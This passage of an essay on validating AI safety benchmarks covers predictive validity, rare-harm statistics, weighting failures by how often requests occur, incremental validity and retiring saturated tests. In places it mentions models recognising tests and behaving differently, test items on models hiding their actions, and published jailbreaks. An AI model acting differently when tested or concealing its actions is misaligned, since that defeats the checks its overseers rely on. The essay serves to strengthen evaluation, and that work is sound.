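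The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so differences between the users of the two models couldn't be the main cause. The team thinks the simulated environment, particularly the system for generating replies, differed too much from the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Many test teams run models in setups that differ from the product in similar ways, so N's makers should check theirs.

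These results have other limits. The team froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production data, but it had changed its method after the model's release and analysed the earlier releases in hindsight. The conversations exclude business customers and file attachments. Since the same graders produced the forecasts and the actual rates, any kind of misbehaviour they fail to detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

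Models are also less likely to recognise simulated conversations as tests. On all three measures in the earlier table, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Using about 120,000 records of its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had an AI model imitate the responses of the tools an agent calls. A second AI model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the imitator got access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

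An outside team can't use private conversations, but it can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which model would misbehave less.

N's makers could select the WildChat conversations that contain harmful requests, have all 20 models reply to them, and correlate the compliance rates with N's scores. These rates would still not measure behaviour in use, but they would be much closer to it than E is, so their correlation with N's scores could replace the missing correlation in the formula.

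### Harms too rare to count

Benchmark scores can correlate with deployment outcomes only if those outcomes vary between models. If none of the 20 models has caused a serious incident, no correlation can be calculated, and the clean record may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose each use of a model independently has probability $q$ of causing an incident. The chance of no incidents in $n$ uses is $(1-q)^n$, which is close to $e^{-qn}$ when $q$ is small. This falls to 5% when $qn$ is about 3. A record of no incidents in $n$ uses is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any incident rate up to about $3/n$.

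A model that fails none of N's 200 items could still fail 1.5% of such requests. After 100,000 uses without an incident, the rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30 incidents a day for a service with a million daily uses. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million uses. These figures assume that somebody notices every incident. If the developer detects only half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The figures also assume that incidents are independent, which isn't always true, since one person can publish a jailbreak that thousands of others then use.

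#### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them mainly report pass or fail rates. Such a rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by the share of real queries that fall into it:

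$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}.$$

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on the AIR 2024 benchmark, and with query shares from WildChat.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
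| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues give 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these figures don't match their own inputs and reverse the order of the two categories. Violence has the highest failure rate on the benchmark, but with the correct figures, sexual content would produce about six times as many failures as violence in use.

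The developer could weight N's categories in the same way, which would probably bring its score closer to what users experience. But the formula is accurate only if a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's. That would not hold if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, or if the benchmark's requests were unusually difficult, in which case the estimates would be too high. The weights also go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

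The frequency of failures doesn't show how much harm they do, because one set of working instructions for a weapon could matter more than thousands of rude replies. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues illustrate how an estimate could include severity by calculating the cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized service. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of relevant queries (about 1%), the chance that a failure leads to a legal claim (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. Much higher damages or a much larger service would increase it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They offer the estimate only as an illustration, and an error in any of the five numbers changes the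 result in proportion.

A benchmark can at best predict how a model behaves per request. A forecast of total harm also needs data on use, because the number of users can matter more than the score. In the team's own test of replies to American teenagers about mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good reply 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

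Yu and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. That is sensible for N, but engineers base their margins on experience with bridges that failed. The 21-fold miss at OpenAI suggests that a margin of two or three would sometimes be far too small.

#### Outcomes that are easier to observe

When the harm itself is too rare to use as the outcome, the developer can choose an outcome closer to the model's behaviour. For a refusal test, the obvious choice is how often the model complies with harmful requests in real conversations. The developer could also count the jailbreaks that outside researchers report for a reward or the accounts it closes for misuse, although both counts depend on how hard people look.

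A nearer outcome is useful only if it is a step towards the harm in question. Compliance with requests for dangerous instructions is such a step, because someone who wants to misuse a model in this way needs it to comply, but rude language probably isn't. Common and severe failures to refuse may also have different causes. A company might add special safeguards for biological weapons and none for petty fraud, so its model's record on fraud would be little guide to how it handles weapons requests. The developer should also measure the outcome by a different method from N's, for example with human reviewers if an AI judge grades N.

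### The objection that catastrophes allow no predictive study

A defender of N could object that nobody can correlate it with catastrophes, because none of the models has caused one, and that nobody should wait until one does. If developers could use only tests with proven predictive validity, they would have no tests for the worst risks. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed.

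A direct study is impossible, as the objection says, but the 1974 standard did not require one in every case. It required a supporting rationale, which can rest on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. For someone to build a weapon with a model's help, the person has to ask for instructions, the model has to comply, the instructions have to work, and the person has to carry them out. N concerns only whether the model complies. The claim that N predicts compliance is much narrower than the claim that it predicts catastrophes, and researchers can test it.

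They can also estimate some failures before they occur. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe in a single trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each request in a small set, then used the riskiest requests to project how high that chance would be for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

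The projection relies on a pattern in the highest chance of a harmful answer among a set of requests. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the negative natural logarithm of that chance shrinks by about the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, the negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, which correspond to chances of about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

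Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but simply counting failures among the 900 might have turned up none and given no warning. Most of their measurements used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general.

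The method assumes that test requests and requests in deployment come from the same source. It can forecast behaviour on more requests of a known kind, but not on a new kind of attack. N's makers should therefore report how close models came to failing each item, and the forecast will be only as good as N's items are similar to real requests.

Williams and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the rate of rare failures: sample risky conversations more heavily, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on weapons, and a developer tests 100,000 of these and finds three failures. The estimate is then that 3 in every 100 million conversations across all traffic are weapons conversations with a failure. A random sample of a million conversations would contain only about 1,000 on weapons and would most likely show no failures among them. The corrected figure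 leaves out failures in conversations that nobody thought to classify as risky.

These methods don't cover harms that depend on abilities no model has had before. Old conversations won't show what a model does with a tool that didn't exist at the time. In such cases, companies have acted without a forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

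Those decisions did not require a benchmark with proven predictive validity, because a failed safety test and a passed one support different claims. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon on one of N's items, it has shown that it can do so, regardless of what N correlates with. If it refuses every item, the developer still needs predictive evidence to conclude that it will also refuse such requests from real users. The objection is therefore a good reason to take failures on N seriously, but not a reason to trust a pass. N's agreement with E isn't a reason to trust a pass either, since nobody has checked whether E's scores predict catastrophes.

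## Deciding whether to adopt the new benchmark

After these checks, the developer can replace E with N, use N only to rank models, run both tests, or reject N. It has to choose separately for each use, because evidence good enough for a leaderboard may be far too weak for a release decision.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace E with N | N reproduces E's scores or decisions on models that played no part in building N, with errors the developer has agreed in advance to accept | Too few test models near the scores where decisions fall, or a harm that only E covers |
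| Use N for ranking only | Both tests order the models in question alike, and neither capability nor format explains it | Unknown or absent agreement among those models |
| Run both | N is cheap enough to screen models before E, or each test catches failures that the other misses | N's results would never change a decision |
| Reject N | A cheaper or better alternative exists, or N agrees with E for reasons unrelated to refusal | Good evidence that N detects a harm that E omits |

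Replacing E with N needs the most evidence because it is the hardest decision to reverse. Once the developer stops running E, it no longer collects the data that would reveal errors in N's results.

### The costs of the two errors

A developer that adopts a bad test may get the false sense of security that Yu and colleagues warn strong benchmark results can create. If the developer rejects a good test, E remains the only one available. Because E costs ten times as much as N, the developer will probably test fewer versions of each model and find some failures late or not at all.

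Suppose a run of E costs $K$, and releasing a model that E would have ruled out costs $L$. If N's result leaves a probability $p$ that the model would fail E, skipping E saves money on average only when

$$pL < K, \quad \text{or} \quad p < K/L.$$

The same test with the same data can be good enough for research but not for release decisions, because the loss from an error differs. If the loss $L$ from a bad release is 50 times the cost $K$ of running E, the developer can skip E only when $p$ is below 2%. A researcher who puts two models in the wrong order can publish a correction, so $L$ may be only twice $K$, and N is then good enough whenever $p$ is below 50%.

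Medical researchers face a similar choice when a new diagnostic test might replace an old one. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends setting the minimum acceptable accuracy before the study, based on what happens to patients the test misclassifies. It sets one minimum for sensitivity, the share of ill patients the test detects, and another for specificity, the share of patients without the illness that the test clears.

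Their worked example is about rules for diagnosing bacterial throat infections in children. The researchers assumed that 35 of every 100 children with a sore throat had the infection, and wanted to prescribe antibiotics to at most 40. With a rule that had 85% sensitivity, about 30 of the 35 would be treated. At most 10 of the other 65 children could then receive unnecessary prescriptions, so specificity also had to be about 85%. One rule reached both minimums, but its confidence intervals extended below them, and the researchers judged it insufficient.

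N's sensitivity is the share of models failing E's release limit that N also flags. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that this share is above 90%. Even if N flags every model that fails E, the developer needs 29 such models, because a test with 90% sensitivity would flag 28 out of 28 slightly more than 5% of the time. If 15 of the 20 models in the running example fail E and N flags all of them, the developer can conclude with the same confidence only that N's sensitivity is above 82%.

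### Verdicts for the running example

N is worth using as a stand-in for E only if it predicts E scores more accurately than a random sample of 200 of E's own items, which costs about as much to run. Suppose the 20 models' scores on E have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.85, N predicts those scores with a typical error of $10\sqrt{1-0.85^2}$, or 5.3 points. For a model that fails 20% of E, the random sample's typical error is about 2.7 points. N would need a correlation of about 0.96 to do as well. Noise from an AI judge would add to the 2.7, so the developer should try both methods on new models. If N isn't more accurate, the developer should reject it for this use and run a random tenth of E instead.

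N is good enough to rank models that differ widely. The two tests rank about 33 of the 190 pairs of models in opposite orders, and some agreement (0.58) remains after adjusting for capability. If the prediction errors for different models are independent, two models' predicted scores on E must differ by about 10 points for a 90% chance that E ranks them in the same order. The developer should not use N to rank the eight strongest models, because the correlation between the tests for those models could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.90.

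The developer needs both tests to decide whether a model meets the release limit, and cannot approve any model using N alone. For a model to have less than a 2% chance of exceeding the 5% limit on E, its score predicted from N would have to be about 11 points below the limit, which is impossible because a failure rate cannot be negative. The prediction errors may be smaller for models that rarely fail, but the developer would need to test more models near the limit to find out.

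N can still save money during development by catching versions that fail badly. If the developer builds 30 versions and considers releasing two, running N on all 30 and E on only those two costs as much as five runs of E, rather than the 30 runs needed to test every version with E.

For now, the developer should reject N as a forecast of harm. Even if E's correlation with behaviour in use is 0.40, N's could be slightly negative, and the 0.40 is itself uncertain.

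### Changing one fact at a time

Some of these verdicts depend on how good E is, and others on how the strongest models compare.

| Use | Running example | Nobody has validated E | No agreement among the strongest models | E correlates with behaviour in use at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Reject N, run part of E | No change | No change | No change |
| Ranking | Wide differences only | Estimates E's ranking, not safety | Weaker models only | Wide differences, with some bearing on behaviour |
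| Release limit | Run both | Run both, but neither settles the decision | E decides, and N screens only weak models | Run both, and E decides |
| Forecast | Reject N | Reject N | Reject N | Rough forecasts, though E is the safer choice |

If nobody has validated E, the developer can't assume E is right when the tests disagree. It should have people read the responses that led to the different results, or compare both tests with a third measure that uses a different method. The verdict on using the new benchmark as a stand-in for E doesn't change, because that use doesn't require E to be a good test.

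The second change needs more data than the running example has. Suppose the developer tests 40 strong models and finds a correlation of 0.05, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.36. It should then check whether E still separates those models. If they all score about 99% on E, the developer can't learn anything about N from the low correlation, and it may need to replace E whatever it thinks of N. If E separates them reliably, N measures either something other than what E measures or mostly noise.

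The last change, evidence that E predicts behaviour in use, is a reason to trust N more, but also a reason to keep E for release decisions. E correlates at 0.80 with behaviour and N correlates at 0.85 with E, so N's correlation with behaviour must be at least 0.36. At that minimum, N would account for only 13% of the variation in behaviour, while E accounts for 64%. A developer that replaced E with N could therefore end up with much weaker predictions.

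### When low agreement favours the new test

Suppose N has 20 items about models hiding their actions, a topic E doesn't cover, and scores on those items correlate with E scores at only 0.10. The low correlation might mean that N detects a problem E misses, but random scores would also correlate weakly with E.

The developer can first estimate how much of the disagreement could be due to noise. For a model that fails 20% of such items, a score based on 20 items has a standard error of about 9 points. If the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is about 0.56. With a reliability of 0.9 for E, two tests of the same property would still correlate at about 0.71. With 20 models, the interval around the observed correlation of 0.10 runs from −0.36 to 0.52, which is entirely below 0.71, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The items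 seem to measure something different, but that could be something trivial, such as the ability to follow a complicated scenario. People should read the failed responses to check that the models really did hide something.

#### Testing for incremental validity

N's incremental validity is what it adds to a prediction based on E. To measure it, the developer predicts compliance with harmful requests in real use ($Y$) from E alone, then from E and N together, and compares the shares of variation explained, written $R^2$:

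$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{E,N} - R^2_{E} = r_{NY\cdot E}^2\,(1-r_{EY}^2).$$

Suppose E correlates with $Y$ at 0.40 and N does at 0.50. E alone explains 16% of the variation. Together the two tests explain 25%, so N adds about 9 percentage points. Some or all of that gain could be due to chance, because adding any predictor raises $R^2$ in the data used to fit it. With 20 models, a column of random numbers would add almost 5 points on average. Detecting a real gain of 9 points with 80% power would take about 70 independent models. The developer should also check that adding N improves predictions for models left out of the fitting.

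Measurement error can make a test seem to measure something new when it doesn't. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of only 0.40, leaves a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales falsely appeared to add information about deaths 92% of the time.

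E can cause the same problem as the heat ratings. If it measures refusal with some error, N may improve the forecast simply by measuring refusal a second time. A larger sample makes this false effect easier to detect, so more data doesn't solve the problem. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 people and a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%. With 20 models, the bigger risk is missing a real gain, but a study of thousands of individual conversations could easily produce a false one.

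A second noisy measurement of refusal still has some value because two measurements give a better forecast than one, but that improvement doesn't justify the claim that N measures something new. The developer can separate the two explanations by writing 200 more items to E's specification and seeing how much they improve the forecast. If they help as much as N does, adding N has only made the test longer. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly account for measurement error, although these need a good estimate of each test's reliability.

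In one real case, a new health benchmark's disagreement with an older one counted in the new one's favour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes scores on HealthBench and on the newer HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of AI. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench Professional score rose from 46.2 to 60.5, while the HealthBench score went from 57.7 to 57.0. Across the eight models in the report, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.60, but at only 0.13 without GPT-5.1.

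OpenAI recommends the newer test for the strongest models because gains on it predicted gains on other, held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older test did. This claim of incremental validity is a better reason to switch than agreement between the two tests would have been. However, the predicted outcomes were also test results, and OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison.

### Retiring the old benchmark

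Faults in E are not evidence that N is valid. OpenAI faced this problem with coding benchmarks in February 2026, when its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Zhu and colleagues had used as one of their expensive references. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Every leading model it tested could also recall parts of some tasks or their solutions, a sign that the models had seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where such recall was rarer.

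The company withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and experienced engineers found faults in 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones.

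OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it was less contaminated, but that didn't show that its tests were sound. Agreement between the two benchmarks wouldn't have shown this either. Both take tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote tests for one particular change, so they could agree partly because they share faults.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, offer guidance on when to retire a benchmark. They list seven grounds:

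- saturation
- contamination, when models have memorised the items
- unbalanced data
- many labelling errors
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in the meaning of the task or its labels

They set no numerical thresholds and expect the list to grow. Some faults justify only partial retirement, such as removing leaked items, while an obsolete task usually means retiring the whole benchmark. They also want outside bodies to be able to retire a benchmark, with an appeals process, because companies have little incentive to drop tests their models do well on.

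The retirement notice should give the reasons, a timetable, an alternative if one exists and guidance on interpreting past results. These criteria help a developer decide when to stop using E, but the developer still has to validate N separately.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers plan from the start to revise or retire a benchmark once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable on it. It also notes that saturation can reflect real progress. If every current model refuses E's requests because developers have solved that problem, E can no longer rank the models, but it can still detect a new version that starts to comply. The developer could keep a small part of E to check for this.

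#### A refusal test that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI replaced a refusal test that had become too easy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported results on both the standard set of requests for disallowed content, where recent models had nearly perfect scores, and a harder set called Production Benchmarks. The harder set used longer conversations that resembled real use, and on it one of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor on threatening hate speech. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting only the harder set.

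OpenAI justified the change by saying that the old test was saturated and the new one was harder, not that the two agreed. That was reasonable, because a test on which every model scores nearly the same can't be expected to agree much with another. The old test couldn't confirm that the new one measured refusal well, so the evidence for that had to come from the new test's conversations and how they were graded.

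### Running both tests and repeating the study

If the developer uses the benchmark for a release limit, it should run both N and E on every new model for a trial period. It should fix N's scoring and the conversion between the two scales before the trial starts. Until the trial ends, models should pass or fail on their E scores, but the developer should investigate any serious failure on N.

During the trial, the developer should not use N's results to choose which models to test on E. If it runs E only on models that pass N, it will never learn how many of the others would have passed E. Similarly, employers don't learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job. After the trial, the developer can use N as a screen, but it should still run E on a random sample of the models that fail N.

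The developer should also decide in advance what would end the trial. If it uses the 90% sensitivity requirement, it needs at least 29 models that fail E. A developer that builds 30 versions a year, a third of which fail, would need about three years. Related versions also provide less evidence than independent models would. Many developers will therefore run both tests long term, unless they can pool results with other companies.

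Even a successful trial applies only to the tests and models in it. The developer needs a new agreement study when either test's items, AI judge, instructions or rules for what counts as a failure change. Such changes are common. The July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 merged the categories for hate and harassment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable with its own, because policies, graders and datasets change. To check whether a new judge caused a change in scores, the developer can keep a few hundred old responses and regrade them with the new judge.

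The developer should also repeat the study when new models are much more capable than those in the panel, or when their makers adopt a new method of safety training or appear to have trained them on N. It should do the same if scores on either test bunch together, which can happen quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them, but GPT-6 Astra already scored 99.99% on one of the evaluations OpenAI reported instead. An unexpected failure in real use is another reason to repeat the study, since both tests may have missed it.

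### What to publish with the score

N's makers should publish the results of the agreement study together with the claims that those results support. Wang and colleagues advise tying each claim to specific actors, targets, model versions and populations. Yu and colleagues recommend "observed frequency" instead of "probability" for a benchmark's failure rate, because readers may apply a probability to situations that the benchmark never tested. They also want makers to list the risks a benchmark leaves out, but only 72 of the 210 they reviewed specified which risks they covered. For the running example, a short statement could read:

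In November 2026, N's makers ran N (version 1.0) and E (version 2.3) on 20 models from eight developers. A separate file lists the model versions, access dates, judge and instructions. The models' observed failure rates on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.85 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.94, assuming independent models), and at 0.58 (0.18 to 0.82) after adjustment for general capability. Among the eight strongest models, the correlation was 0.54 (−0.26 to 0.90). These results support using N to tell apart models whose failure rates on requests like E's differ widely. They do not show which of two similar models refuses more reliably, whether a model that passes N would pass E, or how often a model will comply with harmful requests in actual use. E has no counterpart to N's 20 items on hidden actions, so N's makers report those results separately. They will repeat the study after any change to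 the items or the judge, and within 12 months even if neither changes.

### Would any safety test be left?

One objection to requiring predictive evidence is that it would leave no tests for catastrophes. The objection applies to ordinary harms too, because hardly any safety benchmark has good evidence that it predicts behaviour in use. A company looking for an excuse to test less would welcome such a requirement. Desai and colleagues aim to strengthen safety evaluation, but they acknowledge that people could use findings like theirs to argue against it.

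Developers can avoid this by narrowing the claim to fit the evidence. Almost any competently built refusal test can support a claim like "This model complied with 2% of N's requests", which requires no predictive study. Many can probably also support "This model refuses more reliably than that one on requests like N's", which requires enough items and a sound judge. Only a claim about future behaviour, such as "this model will rarely help people cause harm", requires evidence that connects the test with real use.

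The weakness of this reply is that readers often turn a narrow claim back into a broad one. A narrow claim does little good if the company then releases the model because it passed N. The release decision is subject to the same limits as the claim, so other evidence has to cover whatever N leaves out.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 shows that a company can keep its refusal test and use another method to estimate how often violations occur in real use. OpenAI uses the Production Benchmarks to compare models and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. It used simulated conversations to estimate rates in real use, and predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI checked this method on GPT-5.5, which was already in use, and the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.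 The check was easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, but it compared estimates with real use, which cannot be done by comparing one benchmark with another.
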